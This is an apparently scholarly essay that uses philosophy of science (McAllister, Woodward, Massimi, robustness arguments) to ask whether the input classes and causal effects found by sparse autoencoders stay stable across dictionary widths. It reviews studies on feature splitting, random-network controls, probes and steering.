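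So two accurate reconstructions must be close to each other, even if the dictionaries share no latents. If we apply a readout with fixed weights $\mathbf{w}$ to both, the results differ by at most $\|\mathbf{w}\|(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$. A readout that detects French in the original activations by a comfortable margin will therefore detect it in every sufficiently accurate reconstruction. Since this agreement follows from accuracy alone, we can learn more only by checking whether the dictionaries agree in how they divide the reconstruction among their latents.

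Some facts about the division also hold whatever the network has learned. Dorrell proved, for example, that in an optimal dictionary no latent fires only when some other particular latent fires, so finding this pattern at every width would reveal little about the network. To catch cases that nobody has proved, one can train SAEs on a network with random, untrained weights and check whether the candidate appears there too.

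### How close is close enough?

The tolerance $\tau$ raises a philosophical problem older than SAEs. McAllister (1997) used a version of it in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* against Bogen and Woodward's claim that phenomena belong to the world and not just to investigators' descriptions of it.

McAllister's argument begins with the fact that any set of data is the sum of a pattern and a remainder, in infinitely many ways:

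$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x) = B(x) + R_B(x) = \ldots$$

He calls the remainder noise, meaning only the mathematical difference between the pattern and the data, which need not involve any mistake. Data on the orbit of Mars contain various circles, ellipses and more complicated curves, each with its own level of noise. They also contain a pattern with no noise, which reproduces every observation.

Bogen and Woodward need some of these patterns to correspond to phenomena and the rest not to. McAllister argues that asking for a stable or simple pattern doesn't help, because infinitely many patterns meet any such description if one allows enough noise. A limit on the noise would narrow them down. If the limit is zero, the phenomenon duplicates the data. Any other limit is the investigator's choice, so McAllister concludes that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena. Even the constant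 melting point of lead is only one option, since the same readings also fit a varying melting point with a different amount of noise.

An SAE performs exactly this kind of decomposition. For a dictionary of width $m$,

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m + \mathbf{r}_m$$

where $\mathbf{r}_m$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Each width gives a different pattern, and the remainder usually shrinks as the width grows. McAllister describes Kepler's ellipses and Newton's more complicated curves, which allow for the pull of other planets, as patterns in the same data at successively lower noise levels. Narrow and wide dictionaries look rather like that. Nothing in the activations says which level of error is the right one.

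The agreement condition also requires the researcher to choose a tolerance. Suppose that a narrow dictionary and a wide one each pick out 1,000 tokens as base64, and that 920 of these are the same. Together they pick out 1,080 different tokens, of which 160, or roughly 15 percent, are picked out by only one dictionary. The candidate passes with a tolerance of 20 percent and fails with one of 10 percent. If passing makes something a phenomenon, the researcher seems to have created one by choosing the tolerance.

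### Replies to McAllister

*Data and Phenomena* (Woodward 1989) predates McAllister's argument but suggests a reply to it. Woodward says we should be able to detect the same phenomenon through procedures that produce quite different data, and that it should become more evident as the methods improve. The supposed phenomena of parapsychology instead get harder to find as researchers control for more sources of error. On this view, how well a pattern fits one set of data matters less than what happens to it when the method changes.

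McAllister (2026) replies in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that new data also contain every possible pattern, each with some amount of noise. If a pattern predicts new data less well than it fit the old, he argues, this shows only that its noise level is higher in the new data, which has no bearing on whether the pattern corresponds to something in the world. He concludes that every pattern in the data is evidence of some structure, because something in the world must have caused each part of the data.

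This answer gives a realist about phenomena most of what they need, because the investigator doesn't decide whether a pattern's noise level rises on new data. One of McAllister's own examples shows why this matters. Sea level is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is also some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because of uneven mass inside the Earth, and about 0.2 metres higher at one end of the Panama Canal than at the other, because of factors such as tides, currents and differences in water density. Oceanographers can explain what each of these patterns depends on. If the Earth spun faster, for example, the bulge at the equator would grow. An arbitrary pattern in the same measurements also has causes, but nobody could say how a faster spin would change it without recalculating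 the whole surface.

Apel (2011) rejects the identification of phenomena with patterns in data sets, and Massimi's account gives a reason to agree. Massimi's 2011 paper contrasts a Kantian view of phenomena with McAllister's. A Kantian can accept that phenomena don't come ready-made without accepting that each investigator may stipulate what they are. On this view, investigators contribute the conditions under which anyone could have objective knowledge. Massimi's later definition makes the difference clearer, because an investigator's choice of noise level can't create the lawlike dependency that a phenomenon requires.

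McAllister would object that we still learn about dependencies only through more patterns in more data. That is true of how we learn about them, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary curve is as good a guide to next year's sea level as the spin of the Earth.

The sea-level example also suggests that a realist shouldn't expect one correct scale, since its three patterns have different sizes and causes and all are real. Brading (2010), in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, responds to McAllister partly by urging realists not to rule out a plural ontology from the start. A network could likewise treat base64 strings as a group and also distinguish digits from letters within them. The broad response and the finer one would then both be candidates, with different ranges of widths.

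None of this removes the need to choose a tolerance, but it makes the choice less worrying. Particle physicists conventionally claim a discovery when a signal reaches five standard deviations. A stricter rule would have delayed the announcement of the Higgs boson without changing how the particle decays. Similarly, $\tau$ determines when a researcher may claim agreement. The researcher should set it before looking at the results, preferably by asking how much disagreement would spoil the predictions the candidate is meant to support. They should also report how the verdict changes with other values. The researcher can also include the tolerance in the claim. "These dictionaries pick out the same tokens to within 15 percent" is true or false regardless of anyone's interests.

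Woodward's criterion is hard to apply to widths because a wider dictionary isn't necessarily a better detector. It can lower its loss by making divisions that the network doesn't make. If wider dictionaries were better detectors, the criterion would favour a candidate that appears at 4,096 latents and persists in wider dictionaries over one that appears at 512 and then vanishes. But a candidate that vanishes at large widths may be an artefact of coarse dictionaries, or the wide dictionaries may have split up something real. Projection can help distinguish these cases, because the researcher can check whether predictions based on the broad candidate still hold.

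### When agreement is evidence

The more independent several dictionaries are, the more surprising it would be for them to yield the same candidate if the network didn't really work that way. As Karaca recounts, William Wimsatt, who brought the idea of robustness across independent methods into philosophy in 1981, also recognized pseudo-robustness, in which the methods agree because of something they share.

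Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give the example of the mesosome, a new structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. They had seen it with light and electron microscopes, after preserving the cells in several ways, and had apparently seen it in living bacteria using a stain. Others purified mesosomes and tried to work out their function. Most scientists eventually concluded that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because new ways of preserving bacteria had become available.

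The mathematics shows what independence contributes. The strength with which evidence $E$ supports a hypothesis $H$ is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of $E$ if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. Multiplying the prior odds of $H$ by this ratio gives the new odds. If two pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the truth of $H$, and also given its falsity, Stegenga and Menon show that their ratios multiply:

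$$LR_{E_1 \& E_2} = LR_{E_1} \times LR_{E_2}$$

A simple model shows how quickly a shared source of error undoes this. Suppose that if the network really has the candidate, every dictionary returns it. If the network lacks it, there is a probability $s$ that something the dictionaries share makes them all return it anyway. Otherwise, each dictionary returns it by its own accident with probability $q$. The likelihood ratio when all $n$ dictionaries return the candidate is then

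$$LR(n) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)\,q^n}$$

If $q = 0.3$ and eight dictionaries share no source of error, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 15,000. If $s$ is 0.1, it multiplies them by slightly less than 10, and training more dictionaries can never raise the figure above 10. These numbers are invented, but the ceiling of $1/s$ holds for any positive $s$, so after the first few widths a researcher would learn more by varying something else.

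SAEs that differ only in width learn from the same activations of the same network on the same corpus, whereas ATLAS and CMS recorded different collisions. The SAEs also have the same objective and architecture, and usually the same people interpret their latents.

Stegenga and Menon argue that a shared assumption threatens a robustness argument only if it is controversial. Two microscopes may both rely on wave optics, for instance, because nobody seriously doubts it. By this standard, it is harmless that all the SAEs read exact copies of the activations. But they are also all built on the assumption that a sparse sum of fixed directions is a good description of what the network represents. This is more serious, because the assumption is one of the things in dispute and changing the width doesn't test it.

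Methods can also agree too readily. Karaca describes a safeguard called discriminant validity, which requires that methods not agree when the phenomenon is absent. Physicists on the CDF experiment at Fermilab used three algorithms to identify the decays of b quarks, a product of top quark decay. The algorithms agreed on events with b quarks but tended not to make the same mistakes on events without them. A researcher could apply the same check to dictionaries. If a narrow and a wide dictionary both pick out base64 strings, their agreement is more convincing when they wrongly include different tokens, because shared errors would make a shared bias more likely.

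Collecting methods that work differently isn't enough. Stegenga and Menon argue that evidence from methods with different materials and assumptions can support a hypothesis less when combined than each piece does alone. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, goes further and argues that measures based on probabilistic independence miss the kind of diversity that matters. He suggests an eliminative approach instead, in which, roughly, a new method adds diversity if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier methods left open. This approach is easier to apply to SAEs, because nobody knows the relevant probabilities for them, and it shows what each kind of variation could add.

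| What changes | Rival explanation it could rule out | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Width | The candidate depends on one size of dictionary | Activations, corpus, objective, architecture |
| Random seed | It depends on where training happened to start | Everything in the row above, and usually the width |
| SAE architecture or sparsity penalty | A particular encoder or penalty produces it | Activations, corpus, the assumption of sparse directions |
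| Training data | It reflects the mix of text in one corpus | Objective, architecture, the assumption of sparse directions |
| A method other than an SAE | Learning a sparse dictionary produces it | The network, and perhaps the researcher's own categories |

Changing the training data needs some care. McAllister's 2026 chapter describes how one could leave a cause in place, change everything else that affects the data, and so make a different pattern the most economical description. Something similar can happen to an SAE. If a corpus contains hardly any base64, a latent for it does little to lower the loss, so the SAE may not learn one even though the network responds to base64 just as before. Failing to find a candidate with one corpus may therefore mean only that the corpus had too few examples, but finding it with two very different corpora is good evidence for it.

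Methods other than SAEs offer the most independence. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property in the activations. It needs no dictionary or sparsity penalty, but someone has to supply the labels, so a probe detects Arabic because a person thought to train it for that. An Arabic latent in an SAE is more surprising because the SAE is trained without labels, and the two methods have different weaknesses. A researcher can also use neither method and instead change the text and record how the network's predictions change.

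Very different methods may not be measuring the same thing. Potochnik cites Helen Longino's study of research on human aggression, in which behavioural geneticists, molecular geneticists and neuroscientists each define aggression differently. Similarly, a probe's definition of "Arabic" comes from its labels, while an SAE's Arabic latent fires wherever firing helped to lower the training loss. If the two disagree about a page of Persian, which uses a version of the same script, neither has necessarily failed. A candidate is therefore best described in terms that any of the methods could check, such as which texts produce the response and how much it changes the probabilities of the next token.

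## Classes of inputs

The simplest thing that might survive a change of width is the set of inputs on which a broad latent fires. A wider dictionary may lack that latent, but the latents that replace it (its successors) may together cover the same tokens, so that the class of inputs persists as the union of the successors' sets. Bricken and colleagues' three base64 latents seemed to behave like this. Testing this properly requires a measure of how well two sets match and a rule for choosing the successors.

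### Measuring the overlap

Let $P$ be the set of tokens on which the parent latent fires and $U$ the union of its successors' sets. With $|P|$ for the number of tokens in $P$, three common measures are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap U|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap U|}{|U|}, \qquad J = \frac{|P \cap U|}{|P \cup U|}$$

Recall is the share of the parent's tokens that the successors recover. Precision is the share of the successors' tokens that belonged to the parent. The Jaccard overlap, $J$, is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it falls when the successors miss some of the parent's tokens or add others.

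Suppose a parent feature fires on 1,000 tokens and its three successors in a wider dictionary together fire on 980, including 950 on which the parent also fires. Recall is 95 percent, precision is 97 percent and the Jaccard overlap is 950/1,030, or 0.92. The two versions of the class disagree on 80 of the 1,030 tokens, or about 8 percent, so they agree at a tolerance of 10 percent.

The largest successor fires on 420 tokens, and the parent also fires on 410 of them. The successor's precision is 98 percent, but its recall is 41 percent and its Jaccard overlap with the parent is 0.41. A researcher who looked for the parent's single best match in the wider dictionary would conclude that most of the class had disappeared.

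High overlap is weak evidence if the researcher picked the successors by looking at the parent's tokens, since a large enough dictionary can match almost any set of tokens that way.

Shi and colleagues describe a case where this is a real worry, in a task where a language model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model could use which name comes first. In an SAE, this two-valued attribute is spread over at least ten latents, each of which fires on a small set of prompts with no obvious meaning, and the sets mostly don't overlap. Their union might be a class that the network really distinguishes, or it might be a collection that someone could have assembled for almost any class. The overlap alone can't show which is true.

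### Choosing successors by direction

Decoder directions can be used to choose the successors without looking at the parent's tokens, if latents that point the same way also tend to fire on the same inputs. Leask and colleagues checked this for their GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5, a fitted relationship between decoder similarity and firing similarity accounted for 87 percent of the variation (R² = 0.87). Suvorikova and colleagues proved that direction and firing can diverge completely, but among similar latents in these two dictionaries they mostly varied together.

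The trouble is that fine splitting produces pairs that are less similar. If firing is all or nothing, the cosine similarity between two latents' firing records is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets on which they fire. For the parent and its largest successor in the invented example, this is about 0.63. A successor that fired on just 100 tokens, all of them the parent's, would score about 0.32. If its decoder direction were equally dissimilar, it would fall outside the range for which Leask and colleagues report the close relationship. So direction is a good way to find a parent's big successors and may miss the small ones, which would make recall look worse than it is.

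Another approach is to start with a class that someone has defined without using any dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does this with nested classes, such as words beginning with "a" and the smaller classes of words that share their first two letters. It scores recovery with F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

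Average recovery generally improved with width and was best at about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. For words beginning with "a", however, recovery got worse as the SAEs first grew, which looks like splitting, and then improved again at the largest widths.

The dip disappeared when the researchers matched the sparsity of the smaller SAEs to that of the largest. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from constraining sparsity too tightly. The network's activations were the same throughout, so the class had not become harder to find in them. A researcher who changes the width should therefore also check whether the result depends on sparsity, because a class that seems to fail at some width may really be failing at some level of sparsity.

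A wide dictionary can also keep its broad latent but have it fail to activate on some inputs that a specific latent covers instead. This is usually called absorption. When it happens, the union has to include the broad latent along with the specific ones.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested more generally whether latents fail to fire on inputs where they should. They gave a language model passages on which a latent fires, asked it for ten similar passages, and measured the latent's sensitivity, the share of new passages on which it fired. For a latent that fires on mentions of watermelon, the new passages would be other sentences about watermelons. In a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, average sensitivity fell as the width rose from about 65,000 latents to a million. Even among easily described latents, 82 of 1,347 in one of the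 million-latent SAEs fired on half or fewer of their new passages. Poor passages don't explain the failures, because people found 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83 percent for real examples.

Falling sensitivity suggests that the latents in wide dictionaries often have boundaries that don't follow any distinction a reader would draw. If a watermelon latent had split cleanly into one for recipes and one for farming, the recipe latent's examples would all be recipes, as would the new passages, and sensitivity wouldn't have fallen. The union could still be complete if some other watermelon latent fires whenever the first one misses. Tian and colleagues' method would suit this question well, because the new passages played no part in training the dictionary or choosing the successors. However, they had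 to leave out latents that were too rare or that didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51 percent of latents at the smallest Gemma width and 79 percent at the largest, so the averages describe a more select group as width increases.

### Classes that a narrow dictionary misses

So far, the class has had a latent in the narrow dictionary but not in the wide one. The opposite case is harder. Leask and colleagues' SAE with 1,536 latents has one that fires on the phrase "make sure". Their SAE with 768 latents has no similar latent, and its nearest decoder directions have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

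The narrow SAE nevertheless does worse on these inputs. The table gives each SAE's average squared reconstruction error when the "make sure" latent fires and when it does not.

| SAE | Latent silent | Latent firing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the "make sure" inputs less accurately, but the narrower one's error rises by twice as much. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across the 657 latents of the wider SAE that had no close counterpart in the narrower one. These make up 43 percent of the wider SAE's latents, so missing classes are more than a marginal problem.

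I don't think the narrow SAE tracks the class, even though its error rises when the class is present. Someone with only the narrow dictionary could list the tokens with high error, but the list would mix "make sure" with hundreds of other missing classes and with inputs that are hard to reconstruct. Leask and colleagues could sort the errors by class only because they had already used the wider SAE to find where "make sure" occurs. The raised error is evidence that the narrow dictionary lacks something, but it isn't enough to identify what is missing.

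A better argument for the narrow SAE uses the direction of its error on each token, but it in effect requires a wider dictionary. The table gives only the squared length of each error. If the network represents "make sure" with a particular direction, the errors on those tokens may all lean that way, and a researcher could find the class by grouping tokens whose errors point in similar directions. Grouping the errors amounts to learning extra latents, so the class would be inferable from a dictionary with more than the original 768 latents.

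The realist should therefore acknowledge that the class fails the inferability condition at 768 latents. It can still meet the condition over a range of widths starting at 1,536 if the narrower SAE's error exceeds a limit the researcher set beforehand for every class.

### Is the class in the network or in the text?

A class of inputs could pass at every width from 1,536 upwards without being a phenomenon of the network. To count as one, we have to learn something from it about how the network processes text. The tokens in base64 strings form a class whether or not any network exists, and so do the occurrences of "make sure". An SAE could return such a class at every width merely because the text contains it and the activations carry some trace of the text.

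Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for this by training SAEs on networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They compared each trained model with three untrained or scrambled versions:

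- the model as it stood before training began
- the model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance
- the same random replacement, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output

As a further control, they ran the trained model on fresh random vectors in place of its token embeddings, so the same word got a different vector each time it occurred. The SAEs were 64 times as wide as the activations and kept the 32 largest latent values on each token.

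A language model scored 100 latents per SAE by writing a description of each one and then using the description to judge which tokens in other examples the latent had fired on. The score is the probability that the language model rates a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens stayed near chance. The trained and randomized scores differed more in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

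Width made little difference when Heap and colleagues tried SAEs from 16 to 128 times as wide as the activations on a model with 160 million parameters. The trained and random versions of the model kept their relative positions. So even a network that has learned nothing should yield latents that are easy to describe at every width.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the input vectors already have the structure that SAEs look for, so that $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{n}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of properties of the text, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\mathbf{n}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix of weights $W$, even a random one, gives

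$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\mathbf{n}$$

The directions have changed but $\mathbf{z}$ has not, so the properties are present on the same inputs as before. An SAE trained on $W\mathbf{x}$ could therefore return the same classes as one trained on $\mathbf{x}$. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, and small simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains the results for language models.

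The latents from untrained networks do differ in kind. One fired on the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes, coaches or medical simulators. Another, from a network with random weights but trained embeddings, fired on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's firing over the different tokens in its strongest examples:

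$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. In bits, a latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and fitted their descriptions well.

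Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well find more in trained networks than in random ones, even though average scores don't show it. For classes of inputs, their result means that some classes are better evidence of learning than others. A class that consists of one word is weak evidence, since almost any network will keep different words apart. "Make sure" is only slightly stronger, because a network needs to combine "sure" with the word before it, and even random weights might mix neighbouring tokens enough for that. Base64 is a better candidate, because random embeddings give its tokens nothing in common, so a latent that groups them probably reflects something learned. If a class also turns up in an untrained copy of the network, the trained network may still use it, but the class's stability across widths is no evidence that it does.

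Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a related control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keeping the trained network but randomizing parts of the SAE. In the version most relevant here, the encoder is frozen, so random directions determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 for how accurately a description predicted their firing, against an average of 0.90 for all latents in a fully trained SAE. At one level of sparsity, the single best latent for a labelled concept identified it with an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Unions of several latents drawn from the same pool offer even more chances for a match.

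Their most striking baseline is less of a problem than it looks. It kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, and its latents scored 0.88 for descriptions. But a vector $0.8\,\mathbf{s} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is the starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ is any direction at right angles to it, satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with $\mathbf{t}$. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so training could still bring a decoder direction to a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any useful direction. The encoder was unconstrained, so training could also change which inputs each latent fires on.

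Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while explaining 71 percent of the variance. The SAEs had as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents did not cause the low recovery. If real SAEs behave similarly, the classes that persist across widths will mostly be the frequent ones, and a rare class may fail to persist even though the network represents it well.

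### Probes as an independent check

A linear probe can be trained without a dictionary, so it can show whether a class is merely a product of dictionary learning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and other probes on the few SAE latents whose average values differed most between the two labelled groups. They selected latents this way from SAEs of many widths.

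On average across the tasks, width had relatively little effect on how well the SAE probes did. This is the best evidence here that classes survive a change of width, since one rule recovered a wide variety of them from dictionaries of very different sizes. The probes benefited from being able to combine several latents. When Leask and colleagues let a probe use only one latent from their GPT-2 SAEs, accuracy rose and fell with width in different ways for different datasets. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the results are what one would expect if classes persist as unions of latents while the individual latents change with width.

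The ordinary probes generally did better than the SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues used held-out validation data to pick the best method for each task, they chose an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test result. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use SAEs as classifiers, but it helps the realist about classes, because it means that the information is already in the activations and doesn't come from the sparse dictionary.

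Probes can't settle whether a class belongs to the network or the text, however. If $W$ is an invertible matrix, any linear readout of $\mathbf{x}$ with weights $\mathbf{w}$ has an exact counterpart for $W\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = (W^{-\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot(W\mathbf{x})$$

A probe could therefore work just as well after a random layer of this kind as before it. Probes need the same comparison with untrained networks as SAEs do.

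Ordinary probes can also share an SAE's mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether text written by ChatGPT could be told apart from text written by people, and found a latent that separated the two fairly well but fired mainly on punctuation. The machine-written passages in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. The ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation. Agreement between the two methods would have looked like independent confirmation of a class of machine-written text, although both had picked up the same accidental pattern in the data.

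In another task, the SAE revealed a problem with the labels. The dataset marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a latent in an SAE with a million latents appeared to fire on ungrammatical ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote differed from a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than the ordinary probe did. The probe had been trained on the faulty labels, whereas the researchers had used the labels only to find the latent.

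The hardest disagreements are about where a class ends. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the 0.5-to-1 scale that Heap and colleagues used. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its score dropped to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French for "living room" at all. No measure of overlap on the English sentences could have distinguished the class "the English phrase" from the class "mentions of living rooms". Researchers who make a claim about a class therefore have to specify which new inputs belong to it and test the claim on them. Even then, the test shows only which inputs the latent fires on. The network may still treat the French phrase just as it treats the English one, and researchers would have to look at its outputs to find out.

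## Causal effects on the network's outputs

Researchers can learn how a network uses a piece of information by changing its activations and recording how its predictions change. The second candidate for surviving a change of width is a causal effect, which is the change in the output when someone removes a direction or group of directions, adds it, or replaces its value with the value from another input. Such an effect is close to the lawlike dependency in Massimi's definition, because it relates variation in one part of an event to variation in another. It survives a change of width if intervening on a parent latent in a narrow dictionary changes the predictions in the same way as intervening on its successors in a wide one.

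### Removing, adding and swapping

To ablate a latent, a researcher runs the network up to the layer that the SAE covers, reads off the latent's value, subtracts its contribution and lets the later layers finish:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution from the network's activations. To ablate a group of features, they subtract all its members' contributions at once. The effect is the difference between the network's predictions with and without the subtraction. Researchers usually measure it in logits, the scores that the network converts into next-token probabilities, or as a distance between the two sets of probabilities.

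Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, often where the latent would have been inactive. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give a model the start of a sentence and encode its activations with an SAE. They find the largest value of any latent, add a multiple of it to the latent they want to steer with, and decode the result for the later layers to use. Steering with one latent made the model continue "She saw a" with a girl whose hair was a mess. With a larger multiple, the model repeated the word "hair".

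In a swap, the new value comes from another input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses RAVEL, a test in which a model answers questions about cities. The researcher runs a prompt about which country Tokyo is in and saves the values of some latents. They then run the same prompt about Paris, replacing those latents' values with the ones saved from Tokyo. If the latents carry the country and nothing else, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still give French as its language.

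SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs published in 2025, automates this by searching for the smallest set of latents that makes the swap work. Hoang and colleagues ran the search on three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 latents, and it selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 latents respectively. The number of latents selected for the same effect can therefore vary widely even when the width is fixed.

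A standard objection is that interventions push activations outside their normal range, so we may learn little from their effects about how the network ordinarily works. The repeated "hair" is a clear example. Swapping in values that the network produced is safer, although it can still create odd combinations, such as a city with Tokyo's country and Paris's language. An effect is more convincing if it also appears when the intervention is weak and is larger than the effect of a random direction of the same length.

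### The first-order effect

For small interventions, a formula gives the approximate effect. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be some output of interest, such as the logit of one token, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be its gradient, which lists how fast $F$ changes as each activation changes. Adding an amount $\alpha$ of a direction $\mathbf{d}$ then changes the output by about

$$F(\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}) - F(\mathbf{x}) \approx \alpha\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

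The effect per unit of a latent's activation is the dot product of the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ and the latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. Ablating a latent with value $f_i$ changes the output by about $-f_i\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, and ablating a group changes it by about the sum of these terms.

An invented example shows what could happen when a latent splits. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a parent latent with direction $\mathbf{p}$, and a wider one replaces it with two successors:

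$$\mathbf{s}_1 = 0.8\,\mathbf{p} + 0.6\,\mathbf{r}_1, \qquad \mathbf{s}_2 = 0.8\,\mathbf{p} + 0.6\,\mathbf{r}_2$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so the successors also have length one. If the gradient is $\mathbf{g} = 2\mathbf{p} + 0.5\,\mathbf{r}_1 - 0.5\,\mathbf{r}_2$, the effects per unit are

$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{p} = 2.0, \qquad \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}_1 = 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9, \qquad \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}_2 = 1.6 - 0.3 = 1.3$$

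The successors share the component $0.8\,\mathbf{p}$, which contributes 1.6 to each effect. The rest of each successor differs, raising one effect and lowering the other. Only $\mathbf{s}_1$ has an effect within 10 percent of the parent's.

The shared part has a smaller effect than the parent only because it is shorter. Multiplying it by 1.25 restores its length to one and gives $\mathbf{p}$ again, so its effect must equal the parent's effect of 2.0 whatever the successors are like. This agreement across widths fails the non-triviality condition because anyone who projects successors onto a parent's direction and rescales the result will find it.

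A fairer test recovers the shared part from the wide dictionary alone, by averaging the two successors. The average is $0.8\,\mathbf{p} + 0.3\,\mathbf{r}_1 + 0.3\,\mathbf{r}_2$. Scaled to length one, it has an effect of about 1.77, 12 percent below the parent's 2.0. The closeness of the two values is informative because they could have been very different.

Something like the shared part appears in practice. Shi and colleagues describe an intervention on a specific latent that seemed to have absorbed a more general one. Projecting the general property's probe direction out of that latent removed the intervention's effect, which suggests the effect came from the general component. The result covers only one latent in one dictionary.

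The formula also shows why an effect on a single output does very little to identify a direction. In the example, $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $-\mathbf{r}_2$ are perpendicular, but both have an effect of 0.5. Recording the logits of every token gives a much stricter test, but Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two perpendicular directions can still have identical effects if the later layers map them to the same place.

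They also show why researchers should add the successors together before comparing them with the parent. Their measure of causal similarity compares the effects of ablating two latents input by input. When the gradients are the same on every input, this measure can't exceed the similarity of the latents' firing. Two successors that never fire together score zero, even if both promote the same tokens. A successor with the parent's direction and a quarter of its energy (average squared value) scores 0.5 against the parent. If the successors divide the parent's inputs and keep its direction, their combined contribution equals the parent's on every input, and the similarity is 1.

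The gradient approximates an intervention's effect well only when the intervention is small. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly researchers have to steer with a latent before the model responds. At one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, the model didn't respond to 46 percent of the latents even at the highest strength tested, compared with 2.7 percent at an earlier layer. For latents like these, any strength that has a visible effect may be too large for the gradient to predict that effect.

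### Does an effect need a dictionary?

The expression $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ contains no term for an SAE. Once a direction is fixed, its effect is a fact about the network and would stay the same if every dictionary were deleted. A critic could conclude that causal effects are stable across widths only because they don't involve width.

Researchers can also find useful directions without a dictionary. One method takes the average activation on inputs with some property and subtracts the average on inputs without it. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared this difference in means with directions from 15 SAEs. At a steering strength fixed in advance, all 15 SAEs steered the network better than a random direction did, but only two did better than the difference in means. But like a linear probe, the difference in means works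 only for a property that someone has already thought to look for.

A realist should welcome that effects don't depend on dictionaries, since Massimi's stable events don't depend on perspectives either. Width matters for inference because a network has infinitely many directions, each with some effect, and a dictionary selects a few thousand of them as worth attention. The candidate phenomenon is therefore the effect found by applying the same rule to each dictionary, and that effect can differ between dictionaries.

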